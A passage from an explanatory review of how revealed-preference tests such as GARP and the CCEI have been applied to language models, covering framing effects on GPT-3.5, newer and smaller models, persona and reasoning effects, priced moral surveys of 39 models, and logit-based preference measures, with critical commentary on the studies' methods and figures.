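| Price correlation, points per unit | −0.053 | −0.116 | 0.267 | −0.499 |
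| Price correlation, 11 options | −0.589 | −0.497 | −0.519 | −0.533 |

When the model shared money with a stranger under the new price wording, its average CCEI was 0.698, slightly below the 0.72 of random choosers.

People's scores fell much less than the model's. Averaged over the four tasks, the new price wording lowered the CCEI by 0.027 for people and 0.154 for GPT-3.5. The list of options lowered it by 0.009 for people, which was not distinguishable from zero in the pooled data, and by 0.147 for the model. These declines reversed the ranking, with people averaging about 0.95 under the new price wording and 0.96 with the list, compared with 0.84 and 0.85 for GPT-3.5. Chen and colleagues note that a short menu can distort a GARP test, but people's scores fell very little with the same kind of menu, so the test format is unlikely to explain most of the model's decline.

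#### What the disordered choices looked like

For each task and frame, the appendix has a page of 100 small graphs, one for each run. Each graph plots the relative price of the first good against its share of the total quantity, with a dot for each of the 25 decisions and a fitted line. In the standard wording the lines slope down, consistent with the correlations near −1. With prices in points per unit, the lines are flatter and the dots more scattered. When the model shared money with a stranger, it even tended, on average, to buy relatively more of the more expensive good. With the 11 options, many more of the choices are at the ends of the budget line, where all the points go to one good.

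Some of the practice questions asked for an allocation and a reason, at the same rates in both wordings. The appendix gives one sample answer for each:

| Points on the first good | 1 point buys 0.8 or 0.2 units | 1 unit costs 1.25 or 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Today, rather than in a month | 75 | 40 |
| Self, rather than a stranger | 80 | 100 |
| Meat, rather than tomatoes | 70 | 80 |

The budget in each row is the same, and the first good always costs a quarter as much as the second. The new wording moved some answers towards the first good and others towards the second, though single answers are weak evidence. In the 40–60 answer, the model correctly calculated that its choice would bring 32 dollars today and 12 in a month, then explained the choice as a bet on the future.

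The model could therefore convert points into dollars in the new wording when it wrote out the steps. In the 25 scored rounds, however, Chen and colleagues told it to state only the number of points, so its success on the practice questions doesn't show that it did the conversion when it chose.

### Do equal splits explain the drop?

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model fell back on patterns common in its training text. Writing about dividing things often mentions a 50–50 split, so the model may have picked the midpoint when prices were worded in an unfamiliar way. When the options were presented as a list, it may have picked the first or the last because of the idea of "all or nothing". They call these conjectures speculative and leave the mechanism to later research.

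Their results count against the first conjecture. A model that put 50 points on each good in every round would have a CCEI of 1 and a price correlation of −1, and GPT-3.5's scores moved away from both values. The CCEI would also be 1 if "equal split" meant equal quantities of the two goods, because one of any two such bundles has more of both goods, so the choices can never contradict each other.

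Even splits could still contribute to inconsistency if the model made them in some rounds and chose differently in others. Suppose it splits its 100 points evenly when the rates are 0.5 and 0.7, and gets (25, 35). In another round the rates are 1 and 0.5, and it puts everything on the second good and gets (0, 50). The first bundle would have cost 95 points in the second round, and the second about 71 in the first. The model could have afforded either bundle in both rounds, so the two choices contradict each other, with a CCEI of 0.95.

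A pair of choices that includes an even split always has a CCEI of at least about 0.71. To see why, suppose the rates in the even-split round are $u$ and $v$ times those in the other round, and let $w$ be the larger of $u$ and $v$. The even split would have cost $(u+v)/2$ of the other round's budget, which is more than $w/2$. The other bundle would have cost at least $1/w$ of the budget in the even-split round. The product of these two fractions is more than $1/2$, so they cannot both be below $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. The average CCEI for sharing with a stranger was 0.698, so even splits are a poor explanation for the lowest scores.

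Another possibility is that the model kept putting more points on the good with the larger number. In the standard wording, it divided its points roughly in proportion to the two numbers in the question. If it did the same with prices in points per unit, it would spend more on the more expensive good and buy equal quantities of both at any prices. That would explain why its purchases of assets, and of money on different dates, hardly responded to prices. But a model that followed this rule exactly would have passed GARP. It would also have put 20 points on the first good in the practice questions, where the sample answers were 40, 100 and 80. The scores fit better with a model that used different rules in different rounds, or applied one rule very unevenly.

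The "all or nothing" conjecture is better supported, because the graphs for listed options show more choices at the ends of the budget line. But choosing an end isn't inconsistent in itself. A model that always took the last option would pass GARP, as would one that always put everything on the good with the better rate. To violate GARP, GPT-3.5 had to switch between options in ways that prices didn't justify. The correlations of about −0.5 suggest that it followed prices loosely.

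### Temperature and personas

Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 or 1 did not significantly change the model's consistency or its average preferences. The estimates of $\rho$ varied more from run to run, as expected since a higher temperature makes the answers more random.

Chen and colleagues also asked the model to act as a female or male person, a young child or an elderly person, someone with an elementary school or college education, or an Asian or African American person. None of these personas significantly changed its consistency, its response to prices or its estimated preferences. Among the human participants, however, those from racial minorities had a CCEI about 0.03 lower than white participants, after controlling for age, sex and education.

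Chen and colleagues see the result as some reassurance that the model does not make worse decisions when it plays a member of one group rather than another. It may only mean that the personas had almost no influence on this task. The model made much the same choices as a young child and as an elderly adult, as it would if it split the points according to the exchange rates and ignored the persona. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to prevent offensive outputs may have made the model less responsive to demographic information. Either way, the result is weak evidence about how the model would treat users from different groups.

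### A hundred runs of one model

Chen and colleagues used standard significance tests to compare the scores of runs and people. But the runs are not separate choosers, as people are, because one model answers every set of questions. At temperature 0, the runs differ mainly because the researchers drew new exchange rates for each.

The synthetic subjects from the power analysis, each a mixture of decisions from different runs or different people, make the difference visible.

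| Share that violates GARP | Risky assets | Now or in a month | Self or stranger | Meat or tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, actual runs | 5% | 11% | 19% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, synthetic runs | 7.9% | 26.3% | 26.0% | 8.5% |
| Actual people | 39% | 21% | 48% | 57% |
| Synthetic people | 95.4% | 96.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Mixing choices from different GPT-3.5 runs adds far fewer contradictions than mixing choices from different people, and almost none for food choices. The runs therefore behave like repeated measurements of the same chooser.

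The significance tests therefore show that this model, with this prompt, would very probably outscore the average American on new budgets drawn in the same way, but not that language models in general would, because the sample contains only one model. More runs would make the estimate for GPT-3.5 more precise, and with enough of them even a trivial difference from people would become significant, but they wouldn't show how other models perform.

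The same caution applies to the finding that the model's preferences vary less than people's. In the sharing task, the weight on one's own money had a standard deviation of 0.019 across the model's runs and 0.203 across people. In a 2025 summary of the work, Chen and colleagues contrast the varied preferences of different people with the "highly similar patterns" in the model's repeated answers. But one person who took the test 100 times would probably also give similar answers. It would be fairer to compare the variation between runs with the variation in one person's repeated answers, and the variation between models or prompts with the variation between people.

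#### Missing answers

The model sometimes refused to answer, and Chen and colleagues left those cases out. They report that 4.7% of responses were invalid at a temperature of 0.5 and 9.8% at a temperature of 1, but give no rate for the main experiment at 0. Leaving out refusals would do little harm if they had nothing to do with the prices, but it would make the model's scores too high if the model refused more often in rounds where it would have chosen badly. Wang and colleagues recommend always reporting the share of invalid answers, because it is itself a measure of how well a model performs.

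The human sample may also have left out the people who found the task most confusing, since participants were told in the instructions that they might not be able to continue if they made mistakes on the comprehension questions.

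## Do later and larger models score higher?

The scores of GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, dropped sharply when the wording changed. In 2025, Wang and colleagues gave the risk and sharing tasks to four newer models. Two were large, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, were small, with about 8 and 7 billion *parameters*, the numbers a model learns in training. The large models scored almost perfectly in every format, while the small ones did well in one format and much worse in others.

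### Four models in three formats

In the baseline version, each run was a conversation. The model received one pair of exchange rates, answered, and then received the next, with the earlier rounds still in its context. Wang and colleagues told it to maximise its payoff and return only numbers. They collected 100 runs of each task from each model, then changed one feature at a time. In one variation they put all 25 questions into a single prompt, as in the GPT-3.5 experiment. In another, the model had to pick from 21 listed splits, five points apart.

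| Average CCEI | Baseline | One prompt | 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o, sharing | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3, risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, sharing | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sharing | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sharing | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

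The human sample from the GPT-3.5 study averaged 0.980 on risk and 0.967 on sharing. In the baseline version, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored above the human average on both tasks, and Qwen scored above it on sharing. Llama scored below the human average on risk.

With all the questions in one prompt, Qwen's average on risk fell to 0.739, barely above the 0.72 that random choosers averaged in the GPT-3.5 study. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single prompt gives a model less support for reasoning through the decisions in sequence. A small model might also mix up the rates from different rounds. If it answers round 8 with a split that suits the rates in round 7, its choices will look inconsistent even if its preferences are stable. To test this, one could check whether the answers fit a neighbouring round's rates better than their own.

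Qwen's scores also fell as the stakes grew. Its average CCEI on risk was 0.932 at 10 times the original stakes, 0.899 at 100 times and 0.802 at 1,000 times. Multiplying every exchange rate by the same number doesn't change the share of the budget that one round's bundle would have cost in another round, so Qwen's score would have stayed the same if it had kept splitting its points in the same way. People may reasonably take fewer risks when more money is at stake, but that wouldn't make their choices within a run contradict each other.

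### Size, age or training?

The two large models scored higher and were less sensitive to the format, but four models are too few to say why. The large models differ from the small ones in developer, training data and training methods as well as size, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o. Comparing several sizes from one family would better isolate the effect of size. This would be easy to do, since Meta released Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in seven sizes.

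A later release date does not guarantee a high score. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both released in 2024, averaged 0.841 and 0.739 on risk. GPT-3.5, an older model, averaged 0.998 on risk with all its questions in one prompt.

Wang and colleagues do see progress between OpenAI's models. Presenting the options as a list lowered GPT-3.5's scores but not GPT-4o's, and they conclude that two years of development removed the problem. But the experiments also differed in other ways. GPT-3.5 had 11 options per question and answered all its questions together, while GPT-4o had 21 options and answered one question at a time. They also did not repeat the variation that lowered GPT-3.5's scores most, in which the question stated prices as points per dollar, so it is unknown whether that wording would lower GPT-4o's scores too.

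Training methods could matter too. Developers often tune a model with a *reward model*, a second system that learns from human judgements to give each answer a score. Rankings based on a single score cannot contain cycles. Some newer methods allow cycles, because a group's majority preferences can be cyclic. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that no study has yet run revealed preference tests on models trained in these ways.

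### The ceiling at 1

An average CCEI of 1.000 over 100 runs means that the runs' shortfalls from 1 total less than 0.05. One run could score about 0.95, or five could score about 0.99, if the rest scored 1. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both reached this average on risk, so we cannot tell from this task which is more consistent, and a much stronger model could not score visibly higher.

The ceiling also affects a kind of Turing test that Wang and colleagues ran on the scores. They repeatedly drew one score from a model's runs and one from the human sample, and calculated which was more likely to have come from a person. All four models passed. But 61% of the people had no violations on the risk task, which makes 1 the most common human score, so a model that always scores 1 cannot fail the test.

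#### More goods and more rounds

Adding goods and rounds would expose occasional mistakes, but it cannot lower the score of a model that applies a simple rule without error, such as putting everything on the asset with the best rate. The instruction to maximise payoffs might encourage such a rule, but it doesn't explain the high scores by itself. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the solutions it liked most and left out the payment rule, its average score on risk fell by only 0.004.

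#### A stricter theory

Researchers could also keep the same choices and test them against a more demanding theory. Andrews describes a condition that Echenique and Saito published in 2015. Choices among assets that pay out in different circumstances satisfy it exactly when the chooser could be maximising expected utility with fixed beliefs about the odds and one concave utility function for money.

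Suppose both assets pay 1 dollar per point in round 1, and the model splits its 100 points evenly and gets (50, 50). In round 2, asset A pays 0.8 and asset B pays 1, and the model puts 75 points on A and 25 on B and gets (60, 25). The round 2 bundle would have cost 85 points in round 1, but the round 1 bundle would have cost 112.5 points in round 2, more than the model had, so the choices satisfy GARP and have a CCEI of 1.

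They still fail the stricter test. In round 2 the model bought more of A and less of B than in round 1. In that case, Echenique and Saito's condition requires

$$\frac{p_2(A)}{p_1(A)} \cdot \frac{p_1(B)}{p_2(B)} \leq 1,$$

so A must not have become more expensive relative to B. Here the left side is 1.25. The mistake is easy to see when both assets are equally likely to pay out, as in the experiments. The bundle (25, 60) offers the same chances of the same amounts as (60, 25), and it would have cost only 91 points.

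This test would separate some models that now tie at 1, but it would not flag a model that always puts everything on the better rate, because someone who maximises expected dollars would do the same.

#### Harder formats

A test can challenge a model that follows a simple rule only by making the rule hard to apply. It could state prices in points per dollar, hide them in discounts and package sizes, or spread them across a long document. It could also make budgeting part of a larger job, which even recent models handle poorly. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gave models a budget for using tools to answer questions. On one set of 115 tasks, a route that included an expensive "deep research" tool cost about 322 units. GPT-5.4 used the tool on none of the tasks with a budget of 202, one with a budget of 370 and three with a budget of 644. On another set, where cheap evidence was enough, a version of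 Google's Gemini used deep research on 1.4% of tasks with the two smaller budgets and 19.4% with the largest.

These results show that strong models still struggle to respond sensibly to a budget when the budget is only part of the task. They are not GARP violations, since an agent can ignore extra money without contradicting itself. Scores on a consistency test in such a setting probably wouldn't cluster near the maximum for now.

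### Do expert roles make a model less consistent?

Chen and colleagues had found that personas made no significant difference to GPT-3.5's consistency. Wang and colleagues tested this more widely by telling the four models to act as people of different sexes, ages, education levels and ethnicities, or as members of particular occupations. The occupation prompts were detailed; a model playing a mathematician, for example, received a list of the profession's core and supplementary tasks. None of the 112 comparisons with the baseline (14 personas, four models and two kinds of decision) showed a significant change in the CCEI.

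The same personas significantly changed 36% of the results in a separate set of games about sharing, cooperation and risk, and occupations changed 48%. So the models did respond to the personas, but a role can change what a model prefers without making its preferences contradictory.

Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports the opposite, and Andrews cites the study as evidence that expert roles substantially reduce GARP compliance. Wen used o1-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024 and trained to reason before answering. Wen instructed it to act as a basic agent without a specialism, a biotechnology expert focused on safety and compliance, or an economist. Each agent completed 100 runs of 25 rounds in a task modelled on Chen and colleagues' experiment.

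| | GARP violations | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 99 | 0.916 |
| Basic agent, "new" | 70 | 0.850 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 |

Wen concludes that specialisation causes a "rationality shift" away from consistent choice. The drop in the CCEI is very large, but there are several reasons to doubt this result. The basic agent already violated GARP in nearly every run, so the expert roles had little room to increase the number of violations, and the biotechnology expert had fewer violations than the original basic agent. Wen reports two basic agents but does not explain how they differ. The paper also attributes an average CCEI of 0.873 for GPT-3.5 to Chen and colleagues, whose averages for the standard wording were all at least 0.997.

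The biotechnology expert's score is also hard to reconcile with its violation count. If 88 of its 100 runs violated GARP, the other 12 had a CCEI of 1 and contributed 0.12 to the average, so the 88 inconsistent runs must have averaged about 0.008. But with exchange rates between 0.1 and 1, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, no bundle can cost less than a tenth of another round's budget, so the CCEI cannot fall below 0.1. Either Wen's prices varied far more, the count measures something other than runs, or the scoring contains an error.

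Wen also wrongly treats a strong concern for safety as a departure from economic rationality, and suggests that an agent that rejects every risky option will have a low CCEI. GARP doesn't require anyone to like risk or money, so an expert that always chose the safest option would be perfectly consistent. A role would lower the score only if it made the model's priorities change from round to round.

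Wang and colleagues' null result is more convincing. They calculated that 24 runs were enough to detect a difference of 0.01 in the CCEI on risk, and they used 100, so they are very unlikely to have missed a drop as large as the one Wen reports. But they did not test o1-mini, and some unusual role might still disrupt a model's choices. Testing Wen's roles on Wang's four models would settle much of the disagreement. Andrews also recommends keeping the same role throughout each set of questions, because a cautious expert and a bold one can each choose consistently and still produce inconsistent choices when their answers are combined.

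### Does reasoning help?

Some models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and in certain models users can turn this on or off. Comparing the two settings removes much of the confounding in Wang and colleagues' study, because the developer and size stay the same. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, made comparisons of this kind with small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. They did not use budgets. They tested the four axioms of expected utility theory:

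- **Completeness.** The model chooses between two options, then sees them again in the opposite order. It fails if it can't decide or if its choice depends on the order.
- **Transitivity.** The model compares three options in pairs. It fails if its choices form a cycle.
- **Continuity.** The model chooses between a certain \$20 and a gamble that pays \$30 or \$10. The chance of \$30 rises from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, and the model should switch between the two options only once.
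- **Independence.** The model compares two options, then compares them again after both have been mixed with the same third outcome. It fails if the mixing reverses its preference.

Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often, across model families and sizes. Models that didn't reason often responded only weakly to a gamble's average payoff, whereas the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, when it reasoned, switched sharply from the guaranteed amount to the gamble at about the point where the gamble became worth more on average.

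Better arithmetic may explain part of this improvement. In the continuity and independence tests, the model had instructions to maximise its monetary gain, so each question had a correct answer. For example, the gamble above is worth \$20 on average when the chance of \$30 is 50%. A model that calculates correctly will pass even without preferences of its own. GARP is also less strict than these axioms, since a person can satisfy it while violating independence.

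GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 do not reason at length before answering, yet they had almost perfect scores on the budget task. Tak and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that models without reasoning are unsuitable for economic settings because they often fail basic requirements of rationality. Wen's basic agent used a reasoning model and averaged only 0.916, although that figure comes from a study with serious problems. Reasoning may matter most for small models. Wang and colleagues told Llama and Qwen to return only numbers, so a natural next experiment would let these models write out their calculations first.

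Models that did well on the axioms still behaved oddly in other ways. Tak and colleagues asked for the lowest price at which a model would sell a mug or a notebook and the highest price it would pay for one. On average the selling prices were lower, whereas people's are usually higher. A trader could in principle profit by buying the mug from the model and selling it back at the higher price. Telling a Qwen3 model to act as if it felt anger, joy, sadness or fear also slightly lowered its compliance with the axioms, and stronger emotions lowered it more. This effect was far smaller than the one Wen reports.

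### Models released in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a GARP test on budgets for a model released in 2026. The GARP studies of language models that Andrews discusses in a paper updated in August 2026 all tested earlier models. The near-perfect scores above come from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. Newer models would very likely get near-perfect scores on the standard task too, but how they would do in harder formats is unknown. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024), the largest comparison of models with GARP, ranked 39 models on moral questions.

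The closest evidence on newer models comes from choices between pairs of tasks. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5.4. Each model chose which of two questions to answer, or which of two work assignments to begin, and then had to start on the one it picked. The paper measured consistency by how often three options formed a cycle. Models that scored higher on a general capability index had fewer cycles.

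This fits the idea that more capable models choose more consistently, but stronger preferences can also reduce cycles. A model that picks at random will produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, and one that always makes the same choice from each pair will produce none if its preferences are transitive. A model with a stable ranking but weak preferences will sometimes choose the option it ranks lower, and so create cycles by chance. *AI Revealed Preferences* found that the strength of preferences also rose with capability, so the fall in cycles may largely be due to less randomness in the models' choices. Several models also tended to favour an option because of its position on the page, which could create cycles too because the order was random.

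## Can the indices be applied to choices that are not about goods or money?

Most of the experiments so far asked models to divide points between things where more is better, which isn't true of opinions. Suppose a survey asks how strongly someone agrees, from 0 to 10, that policies should support disadvantaged groups. A person whose view is a 6 doesn't want to answer 10. They also have no budget, so they can answer 6, and we learn nothing about the trade-offs they would make. We can't drop the assumption that more is better, because any choices would then pass the test.

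*Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (Seror, 2024) sets out the theory of a *priced survey*, which avoids both problems. Respondents answer the same questions over many rounds. In each round, every question has a price, and the total cost of the answers must equal a fixed budget. Respondents usually can't give their preferred answer to every question, so they have to decide where to compromise. The method assumes that each respondent has one most-preferred set of answers, the *ideal point*, and that moving any answer towards it never makes them worse off. This replaces the assumption that more is better.

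The ideal point could be anywhere on the scale, so the method measures costs from different corners of it. With two questions and costs measured from (0, 0), a higher answer to one question requires a lower answer to the other. When costs are measured from (10, 0), the cost of the first answer is its distance below 10. This is equivalent to giving the first question a negative price, so both answers have to rise or fall together.

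### Two questions, three rounds

In this invented example, a respondent answers $x$ to the question about disadvantaged groups and $y$ to a similar question about groups that contribute to the economy.

| Round | Constraint | Answers chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x + y = 13 | (5, 3) |
| 2 | x + 2y = 13 | (3, 5) |
| 3 | (10 − x) + y = 12 | (0, 2) |

If the answers were quantities of goods, rounds 1 and 2 would violate GARP, because in each round the respondent spent 13 when the other round's answers would have cost only 11.

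For opinions, whether the choices are consistent depends on the respondent's ideal point. Suppose it is (9, 9). In round 1 the respondent could have answered (3.5, 6), which is closer to the ideal on both questions than (3, 5). They chose (5, 3) instead, so they must prefer (5, 3) to (3, 5). By the same argument, round 2 shows the opposite preference, so the choices contradict each other.

Now suppose the ideal is (1, 1). The constraints force both answers higher than the respondent would like. The same two choices, (5, 3) and (3, 5), are now consistent because they are the closest the respondent can get to the ideal.

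An ideal of (7, 1) is impossible, because (6, 1) was available in round 1 and is closer to that ideal on both questions than the chosen option. Checking the other possible ideals the same way shows that the first two rounds are consistent only with an ideal of at most 3 on each question.

In round 3, $y$ is always 2 more than $x$. The respondent chose (0, 2), which is the closest available answer to (1, 1), so all three rounds fit that ideal. If they had chosen (8, 10), no single ideal would fit all three rounds. Dropping either round 1 or round 2 would leave two rounds that fit a single ideal, so the Houtman–Maks index would be 2/3.

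#### Which index carries over?

The Houtman–Maks index works here because it only counts rounds. Seror explains that the CCEI is harder to adapt because it shrinks every budget towards a common starting point, and these budgets start from different corners. The money pump index has a similar problem, since the sum of costs measured from different corners isn't an amount that a trader could collect.

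Seror gave the two questions to 469 people in France, who each answered them under 19 constraints. The average Houtman–Maks index was 0.82, or between 15 and 16 consistent rounds out of 19. Simulated random choices never got a perfect score, but to interpret the 0.82 we would also need to know the average score of the random choices.

### Five moral questions for 39 models

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* applies the method to 39 models available in October 2024. On a scale from 0 to 5, each model rated whether it is morally acceptable to:

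- withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm
- let machines make morally significant decisions if they are more efficient
- use personal data without consent for the benefit of society
- accept some risk of harm to a few people to save many lives
- restrict individual autonomy to improve overall welfare

Each model had 161 rounds, the first with no constraint. The other 160 combined the 32 corners of the five-question scale with five sets of prices, in which one question had a price of 2 and the others had a price of 1. The budget was always 12. Models often make arithmetic mistakes, so in each prompt Seror listed 100 randomly drawn sets of answers that satisfied the constraint, and the model named the one that best fitted its preferences.

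#### Menus that force a violation

Each constraint has 521 whole-number solutions, so any set of answers had about a 19% chance of being on the menu. As a result, a consistent model can violate GARP.

In the two-question example, suppose a respondent wants to be as close as possible to (9, 9), and the menu offers only (5, 3) and (6, 1) in round 1 and only (3, 5) and (1, 6) in round 2. The respondent will choose (5, 3) and then (3, 5), which contradict each other for someone with that ideal. They would have preferred (3, 7) in round 1, and the GARP check assumes it was on the menu, but it wasn't.

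#### Comparing each model with random choices

Seror therefore asked whether each model was more consistent than random choices from the same menus. The test adapts one by Cherchye and colleagues, which keeps a consumer's budgets fixed and shuffles the proportions in which the consumer bought the goods. In one of their examples, nine choices have a CCEI of 0.984. Of the 362,880 possible orders of these proportions, 2.49% score at least as high, so the test rejects random choice at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

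Shuffling wouldn't work with menus, because an answer chosen in one round is usually not an option in another. Seror instead simulated 1,000 sets of random choices from each model's own menus. A model passed at the 5% level if no more than 5% of the random sets had a CCEI at least as high as the model's. This test also accounts for the models that picked "Option 1" every time, because the options were in random order and always taking the first is the same as choosing at random.

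The comparison limits how often a random chooser will pass, but a consistent model could still fail. Cherchye and colleagues prove that, given enough choices, their test almost always detects an approximate utility maximiser, but their proof assumes that the consumer can choose anything on the budget line. Simulating a model with a fixed ideal point on Seror's menus would show how high a consistent model could score.

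#### The scores

Two models passed at the 1% level, seven at the 5% level and nine at the 10% level. The table shows all nine and four of the others.

| Model | CCEI | Random datasets that scored at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, experimental version | 0.417 | 0.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.400 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 preview | 0.400 | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.389 | 3.5% |
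| Qwen1.5 110B | 0.385 | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.333 | 4.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.385 | 4.9% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.375 | 9.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.375 | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.375 | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.333 | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.231 | 88.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.167 | 98.9% |

These scores are far below those from the 100-point task. Seror warns that the limited menus probably lower the scores, which therefore shouldn't be read as direct measures of how coherent the models are.

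Each of the five providers had at least one model that passed at the 5% level, although the study counts Alibaba's Qwen models under the provider "Llama". Size didn't predict which models passed, since Llama 3.2, with about 1 billion parameters, did so while Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, scored below most of the random datasets. Llama 3.2 1B had the same CCEI as GPT-4o, which failed. Some models needed a lower score to beat chance because the constraints depended partly on each model's answers in the unconstrained round.

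### How many models would pass by luck?

If all 39 models had chosen at random, on average about 0.4 would have passed at the 1% level, 2 at the 5% level and 4 at the 10% level. In fact 2, 7 and 9 passed. If the results were independent, random choosers would produce seven or more passes at the 5% level only about 0.3% of the time. So some of the models probably did better than random, but we can't tell which of the seven passed by chance. A standard correction for testing 39 models at once requires a p-value below 0.05/39, or about 0.13%, and no model met that threshold.

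The study also tested some OpenAI models twice by accident. In October 2024, three of OpenAI's general model names pointed to dated versions that Seror tested separately.

| Model | CCEI under dated name | CCEI under general name | Random datasets at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 0.400 | 0.357 | 2% and 16% |
| GPT-4 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 25% and 97% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.294 | 0.267 | 38% and 64% |

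GPT-4 Turbo was tested under two names and passed under only one of them. GPT-4 was also tested twice, and it scored better than three-quarters of the random datasets the first time but only 3% the second time. Because results varied this much between runs of the same model, it is hard to conclude much from the differences between models.

At least five models scored below 95% of their random datasets, though only about two would be expected to by chance. Ties may explain part of this, because the test counts them against the model. Another possible reason is that Seror used each model's unconstrained answers to decide which side of a constraint its ideal was on. If those answers misrepresented the ideal, a model with stable views could look inconsistent, as could a respondent whose ideal is (1, 1) if we assumed it was (9, 9). Llama 3.2 1B answered 0 to all five questions in the unconstrained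 round, but its later choices best fitted an ideal between 2.2 and 2.8 on each question.

Seror concludes that at least one model from each provider behaved as if it had approximately stable moral preferences, but the evidence supports a weaker claim, that a few of the models probably didn't choose entirely at random. A model could beat random choice by following a rule in some rounds and guessing in the rest. The fitted preferences are also weak evidence of stable preferences. The seven models that passed at the 5% level all had ideal answers between 2.2 and 3.1, close to the middle of the scale, and gave the five questions similar weight. Random choices should produce much the same estimates, because the constraints come from all sides of the scale and treat the questions alike.

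### Reading preferences from a model's internal scores

Another way to study choices without prices is to drop the budget and ask a model to pick one of two options. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this with investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. These choices are still about money, but the method could be used for other kinds of options.

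A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. It first calculates a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. Buchanan and Foster ended their prompt just before the model had to write "A" or "B" and compared the scores of the two labels. If A's score is higher by 1, the model is about 2.7 times as likely to write A as B at a temperature of 1, so the difference between the scores measures how strongly the model favours A.

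They read the scores directly for seven models with public weights, from Google, Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they estimated the probabilities by asking each question 20 to 50 times. Google's interface reports some token probabilities for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so they needed to ask that model many of the questions only once. They then ran six checks, each scored from 0 to 1.

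| Check | What a perfect score requires | Scores of the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model always answers with one of the labels | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | If both labels describe the same portfolio, they are equally likely | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is more likely | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | A model that prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c | 0.857 to 1.000 |
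| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves from worse than another to better, the model passes through indifference | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both doesn't change the odds between the first two | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Eleven of the twelve models scored above 0.95 on transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. A random chooser would score about 0.5. However, in a third of the comparisons, one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, which makes those comparisons easy to rank consistently.

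#### Sensitivity to position and to extra options

Nine of the models scored below 0.1 on reflexivity, which means that they nearly always picked the same label when the two portfolios were identical. This is harmless, since either label leads to the same portfolio, but position also affected choices between different portfolios. Buchanan and Foster showed each pair to the seven open models in both orders. The models never picked the same position both times when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but they did so in 14% of pairs that required a trade-off between the two and in 42% of pairs that they valued about equally.

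The high transitivity scores come from averaging the two orders, which removes most of the effect of position. Someone who asks a model only once doesn't get that correction. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning first, the position bias grew in all four and also changed direction in one.

A score of 0.5 on the independence check corresponds to a threefold change in the odds between the two original portfolios, and the lowest score, 0.122, corresponds to a change of about fifteenfold. Buchanan and Foster suggest that failing this check is closely related to position bias, but the correlation between the two scores across their twelve models is only about 0.24. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0 on reflexivity and 0.802 on independence, while Gemma 2 9B scored 0.797 and 0.327.

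#### How this differs from a budget test

A choice between two options reveals only one comparison, unlike a choice from a budget, but the internal scores also measure the strength of that preference. GARP uses only the direction of each preference, so it wouldn't detect the failure of independence if the model's favourite stayed the same.

Budget tests assume that more is better, whereas monotonicity is one of the properties tested here. Someone who enjoys risk could fail the monotonicity test, so it isn't purely a test of rationality. The transitivity score is also more lenient than a GARP test, because it is the share of separate groups of three that are consistent.

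The method also captures only the model's immediate answer, before any reasoning. Buchanan and Foster used these answers to estimate how much expected return each model would give up to reduce risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, but the estimates could depend heavily on the wording. When a compact table replaced the usual sentences, Llama 3.1 8B went from the second most risk-averse of the twelve to almost risk-neutral. This sensitivity matters for whether the estimates describe a goal.

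Buchanan and Foster then trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have particular levels of risk aversion. On new pairs of portfolios, one copy with a target of 0.0045 had an estimated risk aversion of 0.00456. The training also penalised position bias and sensitivity to extra options. Reflexivity rose from 0.836 to about 0.99 in both copies, but independence fell from 0.920 to 0.800 in the more risk-averse copy.

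## What does a high score show about a model's goals?

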